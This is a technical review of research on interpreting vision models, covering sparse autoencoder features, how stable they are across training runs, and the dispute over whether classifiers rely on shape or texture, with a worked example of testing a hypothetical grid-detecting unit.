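Of the visual properties in the table, depth has the best evidence. Fel and colleagues altered photographs to remove some cues and preserve others, for example with a blur that suppresses shadows or a filter that emphasizes the geometry of the scene. They measured how the 100 features most relevant to depth responded and found three clusters with different sensitivities, though some features responded to a mix of cues. One cluster, sensitive to changes between fine and coarse detail, resembles InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors, even though DINOv2 has a very different design and learned without labels.

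The opposite pairs make it hard to count primitives. Activations in this dictionary cannot be negative, so an axis with vertical lines at one end and horizontal lines at the other needs two features. Whether we count one primitive or two therefore depends on this constraint of the autoencoder, not on DINOv2. The shirts are also hard to interpret, because a feature for white shirts might respond to white, to shirts or only to the combination. Testing the feature on white cars and blue shirts would help to separate these possibilities.

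The most important features for naming an object include some that Fel and colleagues call "Elsewhere" features. For rabbits, foxes, cats and many other categories, one of the top features is active over much of the picture except on the animal, but only when the animal is present. Someone who looked only at the activation map could easily conclude that the feature detects grass or some other background texture.

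### Where a feature is active and what causes it

Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, studied this mismatch in CLIP. They traced a feature's activation back through the transformer and divided it among the patches that contributed to it. In one picture, a feature they called "despair" was most active on a patch of background floor, but spilled pills elsewhere contributed most of the activation. The feature was active only when the picture contained both spilled pills and a frowning face.

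To check the method, they started from a blank picture and restored the original's patches one at a time, highest-ranked first. The feature's activation recovered faster when they ranked patches by contribution rather than by activation. This advantage held in every layer they report, though it was small for features whose activity lay on the object itself.

Han and colleagues also inspected the first 100 features of each layer by hand. Such mismatches were scarce before layer 9 and most common at layer 22, where they affected about 14 of the 100 features. Given the sample size, the true share at layer 22 could plausibly be from 8% to 22%, and another judge might classify some features differently. The low figures for early layers are encouraging for the search for primitives, because simple colours and edges are most likely to appear there. But the method identifies only the pixels responsible,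 so it can't show whether a feature responds to a shirt's red colour or its checks.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) tested whether features respond to a patch's own content, without judging them by eye. They took two crops of the same photograph, the second shifted one patch down and to the right, so that most patches appear in both with identical pixels. A feature that responds to a patch's own content should be active on the same patches in both crops. They calculated the average distance activation would have to move to turn one crop's activation map into the other's, and divided it by the diagonal of the shared area.

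In CLIP B/16, the shared area is 13 patches wide, so its diagonal is about 18.4 patches. If a feature's whole activation moves four patches sideways, its score is 4 / 18.4 = 0.22. Ro and colleagues chose a separate boundary for each model. For CLIP B/16 they set it at 0.14, a movement of about 2.6 patches, and called features below it local and features above it global.

| CLIP version | Local features | Global features | Share that is global |
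|---|---|---|---|
| B/16 | 17,329 | 7,247 | 29% |
| L/14 | 27,887 | 4,881 | 15% |
| L/14 with larger pictures | 22,323 | 10,445 | 32% |

In B/16 and L/14, the global features were active mainly on outlier tokens, which produce misleading bright spots in attention maps. In the version that takes larger images, local features were also quite active on these tokens.

Removing the local features from B/16 lowered the accuracy of a simple classifier from 74.8% to 64.9%, and a score for labelling each part of a scene from 25.9 to 11.7. Removing the global features slightly improved both. The comparison is uneven because the local group is more than twice as large. Removing a random set of features as large as the local group would show how much of the loss comes from the group's size.

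A feature that responds to red, fur or a curve should count as local, but so should one that responds to a small dog. Ro and colleagues point out that a feature labelled "dog" might respond either to the whole animal or to its fur. The score would distinguish these cases only if responding to the whole animal made the location of the activity less stable. The researchers calculated each score from the five photographs that activated the feature most, so it may not describe weaker activity.

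### Changing a feature and redrawing the picture

Instead of changing the photograph and recording the feature, we can change the feature and see what happens to the photograph. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, did this with dictionaries for two recent vision transformers, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. They multiplied a feature's activation by a number γ, which changes a patch token *h* to

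*h*′ = *h* + (γ − 1) × *z*ₖ*d*ₖ

Setting γ to 0 removes the feature, and setting it to 3 triples it. A separate network, trained to reconstruct images from patch tokens, then converted the result into an image. The images that most strongly activated one feature showed birds with pale tails, often in flight with the tail prominent. Increasing the feature made the tail whiter, which suggests that the feature responds to the colour rather than the pose.

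To test how useful these pictures are, they gave GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, various kinds of evidence about a feature and had it predict which of two similar photographs would activate the feature more. The table shows its accuracy for DINOv3 on a collection of bird photographs and on ImageNet, where guessing would give 50%.

| Evidence about the feature | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 74.1% |
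| Top images | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| Top images and redrawn pictures | 68.2% | 71.4% |
| Top images and least activating images | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| All three kinds of images | 74.8% | 76.2% |

The redrawn pictures slightly raised accuracy on birds and slightly reduced it on ImageNet. Across all eight combinations of model and dataset, adding them to the other images changed accuracy by between −0.7 and +1.8 percentage points. Adding the least activating images to the most activating ones raised accuracy more in every case.

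The benchmark also provides little evidence about general primitives, because Gu and colleagues excluded features that were active on more than 0.1% of images or had more than 20% of their activity on backgrounds. A feature for curves, vertical lines or the colour red would probably be excluded on both grounds.

The picture-drawing network has also learned what real photographs look like, so it may add things that usually accompany a property. Increasing one SigLIP 2 feature produced more green herbs, which changed both colour and texture, so it is unclear which of them the feature represents. Gu and colleagues also checked whether steering a feature changed its measured response in the intended direction. For features of single patches, it did so only 64.4% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. For features of the class token, which they steered through combinations of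 patch features, the figure was 87.0%.

Many feature names have not been tested this way. The names of DINOv2's border, register-only and shirt features rest on example photographs and activation maps, and Ro and colleagues' example interpretations of local features rest only on top-activating images. Gorton's curve features and DINOv2's depth features have stronger support, because researchers changed the images and measured the response.

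### Does the dictionary match the network's own features?

A dictionary could contain the features that the network uses, or it could be one of many convenient ways to divide up the same activations. One way to tell is to retrain the autoencoder with a different penalty, different random starting weights (the "seed") or a different dictionary size, none of which affects the network. Features that belong to the network should reappear after these changes.

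Jacquier and colleagues added a penalty to TopK dictionaries for a vision transformer trained with labels. With *k* = 32, the penalty raised the average monosemanticity score from 0.346 to 0.474 but hardly changed the share of variation reproduced, which went from 77.6% to 78.0%. The two dictionaries describe the activations about equally well with different features, so we cannot use reconstruction to judge which dictionary's features are closer to the network's own.

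Higher scores are not necessarily better for finding primitives, either. The extra penalty also raised "class purity", the share of a feature's activating images that belong to its most common category, from 24% to 38%. But a good red detector would have low class purity, because red appears in images from many categories.

Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, found a similar effect in Qwen2.5-VL, a model that handles both images and text. With ordinary training, a feature for a park bench was also active on grass. They grouped neighbouring patches that the model's attention linked, and added penalties that encouraged each feature to be active on one group and inactive on the others. The overlap between features and coherent regions rose from 0.516 to 0.594 in one layer, and the dictionary still reproduced over 99%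 of the variation. Liao and colleagues attribute the stray activity to patches that are similar only in low-level ways. But a texture detector ought to respond to such patches wherever they are, so these penalties may remove the features we are looking for.

For random seeds, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, proposed a measure of agreement between two dictionaries of *n* features:

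stability = (cos θ₁ + cos θ₂ + … + cos θₙ) / *n*

Here θᵢ is the angle between feature *i* and its partner in the other dictionary, and a program pairs the features to maximise the total. Identical dictionaries score 1. TopK dictionaries for DINOv2 that differed only in their random seed scored around 0.5, even after training on more than 250 million tokens. This is well above chance, since the best match for a direction among 32,000 random ones in 768 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.15.

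Fel and colleagues take the score, as a first approximation, to mean that half the features reappear and half are new, but the same score can arise when no feature reappears exactly. Suppose the network represents a curve's orientation as a position on a circle. One dictionary might cover the circle with directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with directions at 60, 180 and 300. Each feature is then 60 degrees from its partner in the other dictionary, so the stability is cos 60° = 0.5, although both dictionaries describe the same property. This example is consistent with *Structuring Sparsity*, which found a single group of directions in InceptionV1 that covered curves at every orientation.

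Fel and colleagues proposed to improve stability by requiring each direction to be a weighted average of real activations. They reported much better agreement between runs, and the DINOv2 dictionary of 32,000 features uses this design. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, object that the distance between the dictionaries was already zero before training, because the program started every run with the same directions, placed at the centres of clusters in the data.

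When Brzozowski and Chung started the runs from different random points, using activations from a small language model, the new design had no advantage. After 50 million tokens, the average distance from a feature to its nearest match (one minus the cosine) was about 0.35 for the new design and 0.17 for ordinary TopK. They also found an average cosine of 0.298 between the cluster centres for DINOv2, because all the activations share a common offset. Subtracting the average activation reduced this to almost zero. Without that step, directions near the data look more alike than they should. The objection removes much of the reason to expect that a dictionary with a different starting point would contain the same features as the one in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, though it doesn't show that those features are wrong.

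Evidence from language models suggests that the truth lies between the two extremes. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of the features in a 131,000-feature dictionary for Llama 3 8B recurred across seeds. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful decomposition rather than a complete list of the features the model uses. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared dictionaries for a trained GPT-2 and one with random weights. Many features recurred across seeds in the trained model but almost none did in the random one, so at least some recurring features reflect what the model has learned. Training the autoencoder further did not remove the instability, and features that failed to recur could still have plausible explanations.

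The design of the autoencoder also affects how stable its features are between seeds. Paulo and Belrose found TopK dictionaries less stable than those with a penalty on total activation, though Brzozowski and Chung cite another study that found the opposite. Brzozowski and Chung's method, in *Aligned Training* (2026), links each feature's encoder weights to its direction in the dictionary, and it improved agreement between seeds for both designs.

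Instability also makes features harder to follow through training. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on ImageNet for 300 epochs (passes through the photographs) and fitted dictionaries to its class token at many points in training and in all twelve layers. If a feature has no match in a later dictionary, the network may have lost it, or the new dictionary may have divided the activations differently. To reduce this ambiguity, they also applied the old dictionary to the new activations and used whichever comparison gave the better match.

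Features moved between layers mostly early in training, and more often towards earlier layers than deeper ones. Features in deep layers settled first. Among the features that Järve and colleagues classified, those specific to one ImageNet category rose from 70 of 825 after the first epoch to 461 of 1,406 at the end. Most of the rest were in a group called "other", which had no separate labels for colour, shape or texture, so the rise in category-specific features isn't evidence that primitives disappeared. The number of "other" features also rose, from 755 to 903. The study used a single seed.

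Dictionary size may have affected these results. Each dictionary had 960 features, too few for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories to have its own. Features in the deeper layers responded to a wide mixture of categories. When Järve and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten broad categories, the early layers had the less specific features instead. They suggest that dictionary size explains the difference, but the two datasets also differ in other ways.

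Researchers can test the stability of a primitive more directly than by comparing directions. They can show the same drawn curves to dictionaries trained with different seeds and sizes, and check whether each dictionary's features together cover every orientation. The two dictionaries in the circle example could both pass this test, despite a stability score of only 0.5. Gorton's comparison of three penalties is a small step towards such a test, but it followed only the features related to one neuron.

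## Which properties the classifier's decisions depend on

A network may contain neurons that detect curves or colours but hardly use them when it classifies an object. To find out which properties affect the classification, researchers alter the photograph and look only at the predicted category. A cue-conflict experiment measures the classifier's preference between shape and texture by combining the shape of one object with the texture of another and recording which of the two objects it predicts. A suppression experiment measures the classifier's reliance on a property by weakening that property and recording how far accuracy falls.

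A classifier's preference for a cue can differ from its reliance on it. Suppose a classifier recognises cats equally well by outline or by fur, but uses the fur whenever the two disagree. It would always choose the texture in a cue-conflict experiment, but it would lose no accuracy in a suppression experiment if the fur were smoothed, because the outline is enough.

### Cats with elephant skin

Much of the debate goes back to *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* by Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018). They began with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, bottle and truck, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. For an animal, the texture was typically a patch of skin or fur. For many manufactured objects, it was a picture of many copies side by side, because a wall of bottles looks much the same everywhere even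 though each bottle has a shape. They kept only pictures that all four tested networks classified correctly.

Geirhos and colleagues then used style transfer to combine the objects with the textures, producing 1,280 images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Style transfer adjusts an image until its activations in a trained network resemble those of the object photograph and its Gram matrices resemble those of the texture picture. They also tried silhouettes and line drawings, but these differ so much from the training photographs that a failure on them may have little to do with shape.

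The result is a single ratio:

shape bias = (answers that name the shape) / (answers that name the shape or the texture)

If a network's answer matches the shape in 15 of 100 images, the texture in 45 and neither in 40, its shape bias is 15/60, or 25%, because the 40 other answers are excluded. The measured shape biases were 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Ten people, who saw each image for a fraction of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons, had a shape bias of 95.9%.

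The network's design does not force this preference for texture. Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81%. Networks trained on ordinary photographs seem to rely on texture because small details are often enough to identify the category. A network limited to windows 9 pixels wide had the right category among its first five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary photographs, but only 10.0% of repainted ones when it was trained and tested on those.

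In the same year, Baker, Lu and colleagues distinguished local from global shape in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*. Neither VGG-19 nor AlexNet named any of 40 outline drawings correctly on the first guess. With solid black silhouettes, VGG-19 had the right name among its first five guesses for 20 of 40, so contours contributed something. Baker and colleagues then disrupted the overall shape while preserving local features. People's accuracy fell to 28%, but the networks gave the same names as for ordinary shapes. When the researchers changed the local contour instead, people had no difficulty but the networks failed. Baker and colleagues conclude that these networks have access to relations between nearby edges but not to an object's global shape.

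### Objections to cue conflict

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises three objections to the cue-conflict images and the way people answered. Style transfer copies colours and pieces of contour along with the texture. It also covers the background, so the texture takes up more of the picture than the shape does. Finally, the icons people clicked were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

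In an earlier experiment, Baker and colleagues filled each of 40 silhouettes with the texture of another object and left the background untextured. VGG-19's first guess matched the shape for five images and the texture for four, a shape bias of 56%, compared with 17.2% for the similar VGG-16 on the style-transfer images. Nine answers are too few to establish a difference, but the higher shape bias is consistent with the objection about the background. The effect of the icons is harder to judge, because Burgert and colleagues used written category names in their own study of people but did not show them any cue-conflict images.

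*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that the ratio itself causes further problems. A network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, the same as one that names them in 80% and 20%. A rise in shape bias may therefore mean only that a network has become worse at recognising textures. Shape bias also depends on the list of permitted answers. When every ImageNet category was available, the convolutional networks in the comparison named the shape in an average of 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%, implying a shape bias of 16%. With a restricted list, the averages were 20% and 30%, implying a shape bias of 40%.

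Kim and colleagues also asked 88 people to identify shapes and textures in such images. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees. It was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture, so people may prefer shape partly because they could not recognise some of the textures.

Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, avoids the conflict by presenting shapes from ten categories and textures from ten others in separate images. It scores how high a model ranks the correct category among all the categories. Convolutional networks got 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures right on the first guess. The texture categories, such as strawberries and brain coral, may be easier to recognise than the shape categories, such as clocks and hourglasses, so the gap doesn't show that the networks favour texture.

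### Removing one property at a time

Burgert and colleagues measured reliance instead, using 50 photographs from each of 16 categories. They mostly chose photographs that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence, and applied three transformations:

- To disrupt shape, they cut the photograph into a grid of squares and shuffled them. A grid of 3 by 3, with squares about 75 pixels wide, disrupts global shape. A grid of 6 by 6, with squares about 37 pixels wide, also disrupts local shape.
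- To suppress texture, they used a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours and gives more weight to neighbours of similar colour. This smooths surfaces and keeps most strong edges.
- To suppress colour, they turned the photograph grey, as in the tests of single colour neurons.

Twenty people took part in the human study. Each saw only one version of any given photograph, for 200 milliseconds, and then chose one of 16 names or "not clear". A network was counted as correct only if it gave the right category a probability above one half. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept.

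| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (recent convolutional network) | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| MobileNetV3 | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |
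| ViT (vision transformer) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP, transformer version | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. Their scoring rule does not explain this result, since the standard ResNet-50 still kept only 36% of its accuracy with local shape disrupted, compared with 84% with texture suppressed, when they took the most probable category as the answer.

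The pattern also held across ImageNet's 1,000 categories, where a ResNet-50 kept on average 24% of its accuracy when local shape was disrupted and 62% when texture was suppressed. Networks trained on medical images instead depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images more on texture.

### How much each transformation removes

The comparison is fair only if the filter weakens texture about as much as shuffling weakens shape, and Burgert and colleagues' measurements suggest that it weakens texture less. They measured texture by the variation in brightness within small windows and by the share of rapid changes between light and dark. For shape, they compared the edges at each position with those in the original. With the original scored as 1, the filter left 0.52 of the texture and 0.80 of the shape. Shuffling a 6 by 6 grid left 1.00 of the texture and 0.18 of the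 shape.

A crude correction is to divide each loss of accuracy by the share of the signal removed. For the standard ResNet-50, this gives 0.205/0.479 = 0.43 for texture and 0.724/0.824 = 0.88 for local shape. Local shape still matters more, but the correction assumes that accuracy falls in proportion to the signal removed. If half of a texture is enough to recognise it, a network could depend entirely on texture and lose little accuracy unless the filter were much stronger.

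Both measures can mislead. The shape score compares pictures position by position, so it falls when a picture moves sideways, even if every shape is intact. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this with a shift of only five pixels in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*. The texture score is capped at 1, so a score of 1.00 cannot reveal the detail that shuffling adds by creating sharp seams between squares.

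Burgert and colleagues measured the effect of the seams by copying them from a shuffled photograph onto the unshuffled original. With an 8 by 8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 0.54 on these pictures and 0.07 on shuffled ones. The seams alone therefore account for roughly half of the loss at this grid size, although they also interrupt some of the object's contours. ConvNeXtV2 scored 0.91 and 0.35, so the seams account for much less of its loss. The seams are not the whole explanation, as Burgert and colleagues rightly say, but they make the standard network look more dependent on local shape than it is.

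Modern training may also help networks cope with seams. CutMix, a common technique, pastes a rectangle from one training photograph into another, which creates similar edges. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that training methods of this kind could affect their results, and their list of training settings supports the concern. The four convolutional networks trained with CutMix kept 44% to 65% of their accuracy when local shape was disrupted, compared with 22% to 42% for the four trained without it. These networks also differ in other ways, so CutMix may not be the cause of the gap.

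### Are local shape and texture different things?

The distinction depends largely on repetition. Suppose an animal's eye is 20 pixels wide and falls at a random position on a grid of 37-pixel squares. The chance that no seam cuts it is about (17/37)², or 21%, so shuffling usually breaks it up. If a pattern contains 100 elements of the same size, about 21 of them remain whole, which may be enough to identify the pattern. Shuffling should therefore affect categories with a repeating pattern least. Zebra, spider's web, corn and stone wall are indeed among the ImageNet categories that Burgert and colleagues list as relying unusually little on local shape.

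The filter averages over a neighbourhood about 12 pixels wide, so it removes fine fur but leaves much of a zebra's broad stripes, which are also texture. A network that recognised zebras entirely by their stripes could therefore pass the texture test with little loss of accuracy. Kim and colleagues similarly object that the suppression method does not fully account for low-level texture cues.

This overlap may explain much of the disagreement. Style transfer carries small pieces of contour along with the texture, so a network that depends on these pieces will seem to rely on texture in a cue-conflict experiment. Shuffling breaks many of the same pieces, so the same network will seem to rely on local shape in a suppression experiment. Both results fit Baker and colleagues' conclusion that the networks use relations between nearby edges.

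### Matching the damage

Jiang and colleagues tried to make the two kinds of suppression comparable. They used Gaussian blur to suppress texture, and replaced shuffling with a smooth warping of the picture that leaves no seams. For each strength of blur or warping, they measured how well simple, hand-designed image measurements could still separate the 16 categories. The separation *J* is the spread between the categories' averages divided by the spread of pictures within each category, and the damage is

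SDI = 1 − *J*(altered pictures) / *J*(original pictures)

If the separation falls from 4 to 3, the damage is 0.25, whichever transformation caused it. At similar levels of damage, all five convolutional networks that Jiang and colleagues tested lost more accuracy under blur than under warping. They conclude that the networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of Burgert and colleagues' result.

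However, it is unclear how much of this reversal comes from matching the damage. Without matching, at one pair of settings that Jiang and colleagues chose as representative, ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under warping. Three of the other four networks also kept more of their accuracy under warping. Replacing shuffling with warping may therefore explain much of the reversal. Applying the damage index to shuffled and bilaterally filtered pictures would help settle this.

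Jiang and colleagues fitted the space in which they measure separation to the same 800 photographs that supply the original value of the index *J*. With up to 512 measurements for 800 photographs, a program can separate categories partly by chance. Some of the apparent damage may therefore come from any change to the photographs, even one that removes no information about the category. Blur also weakens the edges that define shape, so a loss of accuracy under blur can't be attributed to texture alone.

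Blur can fail as a test of texture for another reason. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, trained networks on pictures of tissue, textiles and terrain, whose categories depend mostly on texture. The networks based most of their decisions on a few very gradual changes in brightness across the picture, which Şirin and colleagues attribute to background features such as shading. Mild blurring hardly affected accuracy. But when they removed the gradual changes and retrained the networks, accuracy rose by up to 10%. The finer patterns had contained useful information that the original networks mostly did not use, so a property can define a category without a classifier relying on it.

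### Shape in recent models

Cue-conflict results for standard networks have changed little. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning* (2026), a ResNet-50 named the shape in 19% of images and the texture in 55%, which implies a shape bias of about 26% if both are shares of all images. When the shape belonged to an unfamiliar category, it named the texture in 70%. A vision transformer named familiar shapes more often, in 34% of images, but it also named the texture more often when the shape was unfamiliar, by about 15 percentage points.

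A model with a higher shape bias is not necessarily better at recognising an object's overall form. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pairs of generated pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. The pieces might show a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. A model scores a point only if it names both correctly. With nine possible categories, guessing would succeed on about 1% of pairs.

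| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Both pictures correct |
|---|---|---|
| Network limited to 33-pixel windows | 61% | 6% |
| ResNet-50 | Not compared here | 17% |
| Vision transformer trained with labels | 76% | 24% |
| SigLIP transformer, trained with captions | 75% | 78% |

The two transformers are almost equally accurate on ImageNet but differ greatly on the anagrams. The poor result for the network with small windows suggests that details at the joins between pieces are not enough to do well on them. Doshi and colleagues also found that training on repainted photographs greatly raised shape bias but had little or no effect on the anagram score. Across 86 models, the two measures correlated at 0.64. The anagrams imitate paintings, so unfamiliarity with that style could lower some models' scores.

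Training with language may encourage the use of shape. CLIP came closest to people in Burgert and colleagues' experiment. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), models trained with language guidance followed shape more often than standard models on small cue-conflict images. However, CLIP and SigLIP also learned from far more pictures than a standard ResNet-50, so their results do not isolate the effect of language.

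### From the classifier to its features

Cue conflict and suppression tests need no labels for colour, shape or texture, because the researchers know what they changed. They need only object categories to score the classifier's answers. But like tests of a whole network on grey photographs, these tests do not show which units represent the property.

A small loss doesn't show that the corresponding features are missing, either. A network may hold usable information about shape that stronger cues override, a difficulty Baker and colleagues call the "latency problem".

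Doshi and colleagues compared the models' activations for different pictures at each layer. In ResNet-50, the activations for two pictures made from the same pieces remained more alike than those for two pictures of the same animal, even at the last layer. In a large transformer trained with captions, sharing the same pieces had almost no effect on how similar the activations were by the last layer. This comparison shows where in a network the arrangement of the pieces begins to matter, but not which units represent it.

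Combining suppression with an intervention on a unit could make that connection. If a unit contributes to the answer only through texture, setting it to zero should reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs and have much less effect on photographs with the texture suppressed.

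## Testing one feature without labels: a worked example

This example uses an imaginary unit in a 512-unit middle layer of an ImageNet classifier. The photographs that activate it most show a chain-link fence, a crossword, a tiled floor, a waffle and other grids, so a researcher might call it a grid detector. All the numbers for this unit are made up for illustration, but numbers credited to named studies are real.

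### A prediction that could fail

The researcher should first write down what the name implies, with thresholds:

- In drawings that vary in pattern, colour and outline, pattern accounts for at least half of the variance in the unit's activation, and colour and outline for less than 15% each.
- The average response to grids is at least twice the response to any other pattern.
- In photographs, removing the grid lowers the activation by at least 70%, and changing its colour lowers it by at most 20%.
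- Without the unit, the classifier makes more mistakes on chain-link fences, window screens and crosswords.

The thresholds are a matter of judgement, but setting them first prevents the researcher from adjusting them to fit the results. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, warn that people are more likely to notice changes in a property they already have in mind. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends registering analyses in advance, as psychologists began to do after a wave of false positives.

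Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, tested descriptions without revising them afterwards. For each of 205 neurons in area V4 of macaques, a language model wrote a description based on the 15 most and 15 least activating photographs, and an image generator drew new pictures from it. In a computer model of the neurons, the new pictures drove 96.1% of them above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural photographs, compared with about 10% for random photographs. The descriptions therefore capture something that excites most of the neurons. But a picture of "a red grid on a round plate" combines colour, texture and shape, so it can't show which of them matters.

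### Crossing colour, pattern and outline

To separate the properties, the researcher draws every combination of 6 colours, 6 patterns and 6 outlines, which makes 216 pictures. Every pattern then appears equally often in every colour and outline, unlike in photographs, where grids tend to occur on fences and floors.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, used a larger set of this kind, called Trifeature. *What to align in multimodal contrastive learning?* (2024) describes its ten shapes, ten colours and ten textures, including stripes and a grid. A program places each shape at a random position, tilts it by up to 45 degrees and tilts the texture separately. For *SynCo* (2026), a study of models that combine several inputs, researchers drew each training combination three times. Repeated drawings also help when testing a unit, because they show how much its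 response depends on position and tilt.

The patterns largely determine how strict the test is. They should include some that resemble a grid but aren't one, such as stripes, dots in regular rows and crossings at random positions. The colours should be equally bright, as in Taylor and Xu's experiment, because a brighter colour could give the grid more contrast.

Even a plain background can affect a network's activations. In *Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery*, Aubry and Russell (2015) gave AlexNet images of a coloured square on a background of another colour. In the last hidden layer, the background's colour accounted for 39.9% of the variance in the activations and the square's colour for 19.2%. Our researcher therefore uses the same grey background throughout.

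### Dividing the variance

Let *y*(*c*, *p*, *o*) be the unit's activation for colour *c*, pattern *p* and outline *o*. Aubry and Russell's method splits it into five parts:

*y*(*c*, *p*, *o*) = *m* + *C*(*c*) + *P*(*p*) + *O*(*o*) + *R*(*c*, *p*, *o*)

Here *m* is the average over all 216 pictures. *P*(*p*) is the average for the 36 pictures with pattern *p*, minus *m*, and *C* and *O* are the same for colour and outline. These are the main effects. The remainder *R* contains the interactions, which are effects of particular combinations. Because every combination appears equally often, the parts are uncorrelated and their variances add up:

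var(*y*) = var(*C*) + var(*P*) + var(*O*) + var(*R*)

The pattern share is var(*P*) / var(*y*). For the hypothetical unit, the shares are 62% for pattern, 8% for colour, 5% for outline and 25% for interactions. The first prediction holds, but we can't tell from these shares which pattern the unit prefers. The table gives average responses for three units with the same pattern share.

| Pattern | Our unit | Stripe detector | Detector of any pattern |
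|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 8 | 3 | 6.9 |
| Stripes | 3 | 8 | 6.9 |
| Dots in rows | 2 | 2 | 6.9 |
| Crossings at random positions | 2 | 2 | 6.9 |
| Speckle | 1 | 1 | 6.9 |
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In each column, the variance of the averages is about 6.6. If the total variance is 10.6, the pattern share is 62% in all three columns. Only our unit meets the second prediction, that grids produce at least twice the response of any other pattern.

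Other splits would refute the name outright:

| Pattern | Colour | Outline | Interactions | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 66% | 4% | 22% | The unit responds to a colour that the top images share |
| 9% | 6% | 60% | 25% | The unit responds to an outline, such as a square |
| 14% | 14% | 0% | 71% | The unit needs a certain colour and pattern together |

The last row shows how a perfect detector of red grids would respond, with an activation of 1 for the six red grids and 0 for the other 210 pictures. Its average activation is 1/6 across all grids and 1/6 across all red pictures, so these two main effects each account for only 5/35 of the variance, and the interactions account for 25/35. If a researcher tested it only on red pictures, it would look like a perfect grid detector.

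The 25% for interactions therefore needs an explanation, and there may be a harmless one. If a colour scales every response by the same factor, it changes the response to grids more than the response to stripes, and this difference counts as an interaction. To test this, the researcher checks each of the 36 pairs of colour and outline and finds that the grid produces the highest response in 34. Both exceptions are narrow stars, which have room for only a few crossings.

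The shares also depend on how widely each property varies. Six shades of orange would have made colour look unimportant for almost any unit.

Aubry and Russell applied the method to whole layers. They showed AlexNet a small black rectangle and varied its position and proportions. After the fifth convolutional layer, position accounted for 49.8% of the variance and proportions for 9.5%. In the last hidden layer, position accounted for 33.9% and proportions for 37.0%, so the later layer depended more on shape and less on position.

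Some simpler measures leave interactions out. *Integrative characterization of the topography of V4 neural codes using deep learning* (2025) compares the standard deviation of a modelled neuron's responses across a set of shapes with that across a set of textures:

index = (SD for shapes − SD for textures) / (SD for shapes + SD for textures)

The index runs from −1 for texture to +1 for shape. A unit that responded equally to every texture would not score as a texture unit, because its responses would have no spread across textures. *Shape or Texture* instead correlates a neuron's activations across pairs of images that share a shape or a texture. By this measure, networks limited to small windows of the image have more neurons for texture than for shape, as expected.

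### Measuring grids in photographs

The unit may behave differently in photographs. The researcher has no labels for grids in these, but can compute a grid score from the pixels. One way is to shift a patch of the photograph sideways and correlate its brightness with that of the original patch. If the patch contains a grid with lines 12 pixels apart, the correlation falls as the shift approaches 6 pixels and rises again at 12, and the same happens with a vertical shift. The grid score is the smaller of the two rises, so rises of 0.9 and 0.7 give a score of 0.7. Upright stripes score 0 because shifting them vertically doesn't change the patch. If the pattern is tilted, the program first turns the patch until its strongest lines are upright, so tilted stripes also score 0.

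This score defines a grid as any pattern that repeats in two directions. Dots in regular rows therefore score as highly as crossing lines, although in the drawings the unit responded four times as strongly to grids as to dots.

DuTell, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *GramStatTexNet*, computed a much richer description of texture. They passed pictures through filters of known size, angle and colour, and correlated the filters' outputs to get 28,929 measurements. The measurements belong to families with known meanings, such as correlations between filters that differ only in angle. A program grouped the categories of the Describable Textures Dataset by their averages for each family, and it placed chequered, striped, polka-dotted and grid textures close together. These averages are therefore good at finding regular patterns, but may not be enough to tell a grid from stripes.

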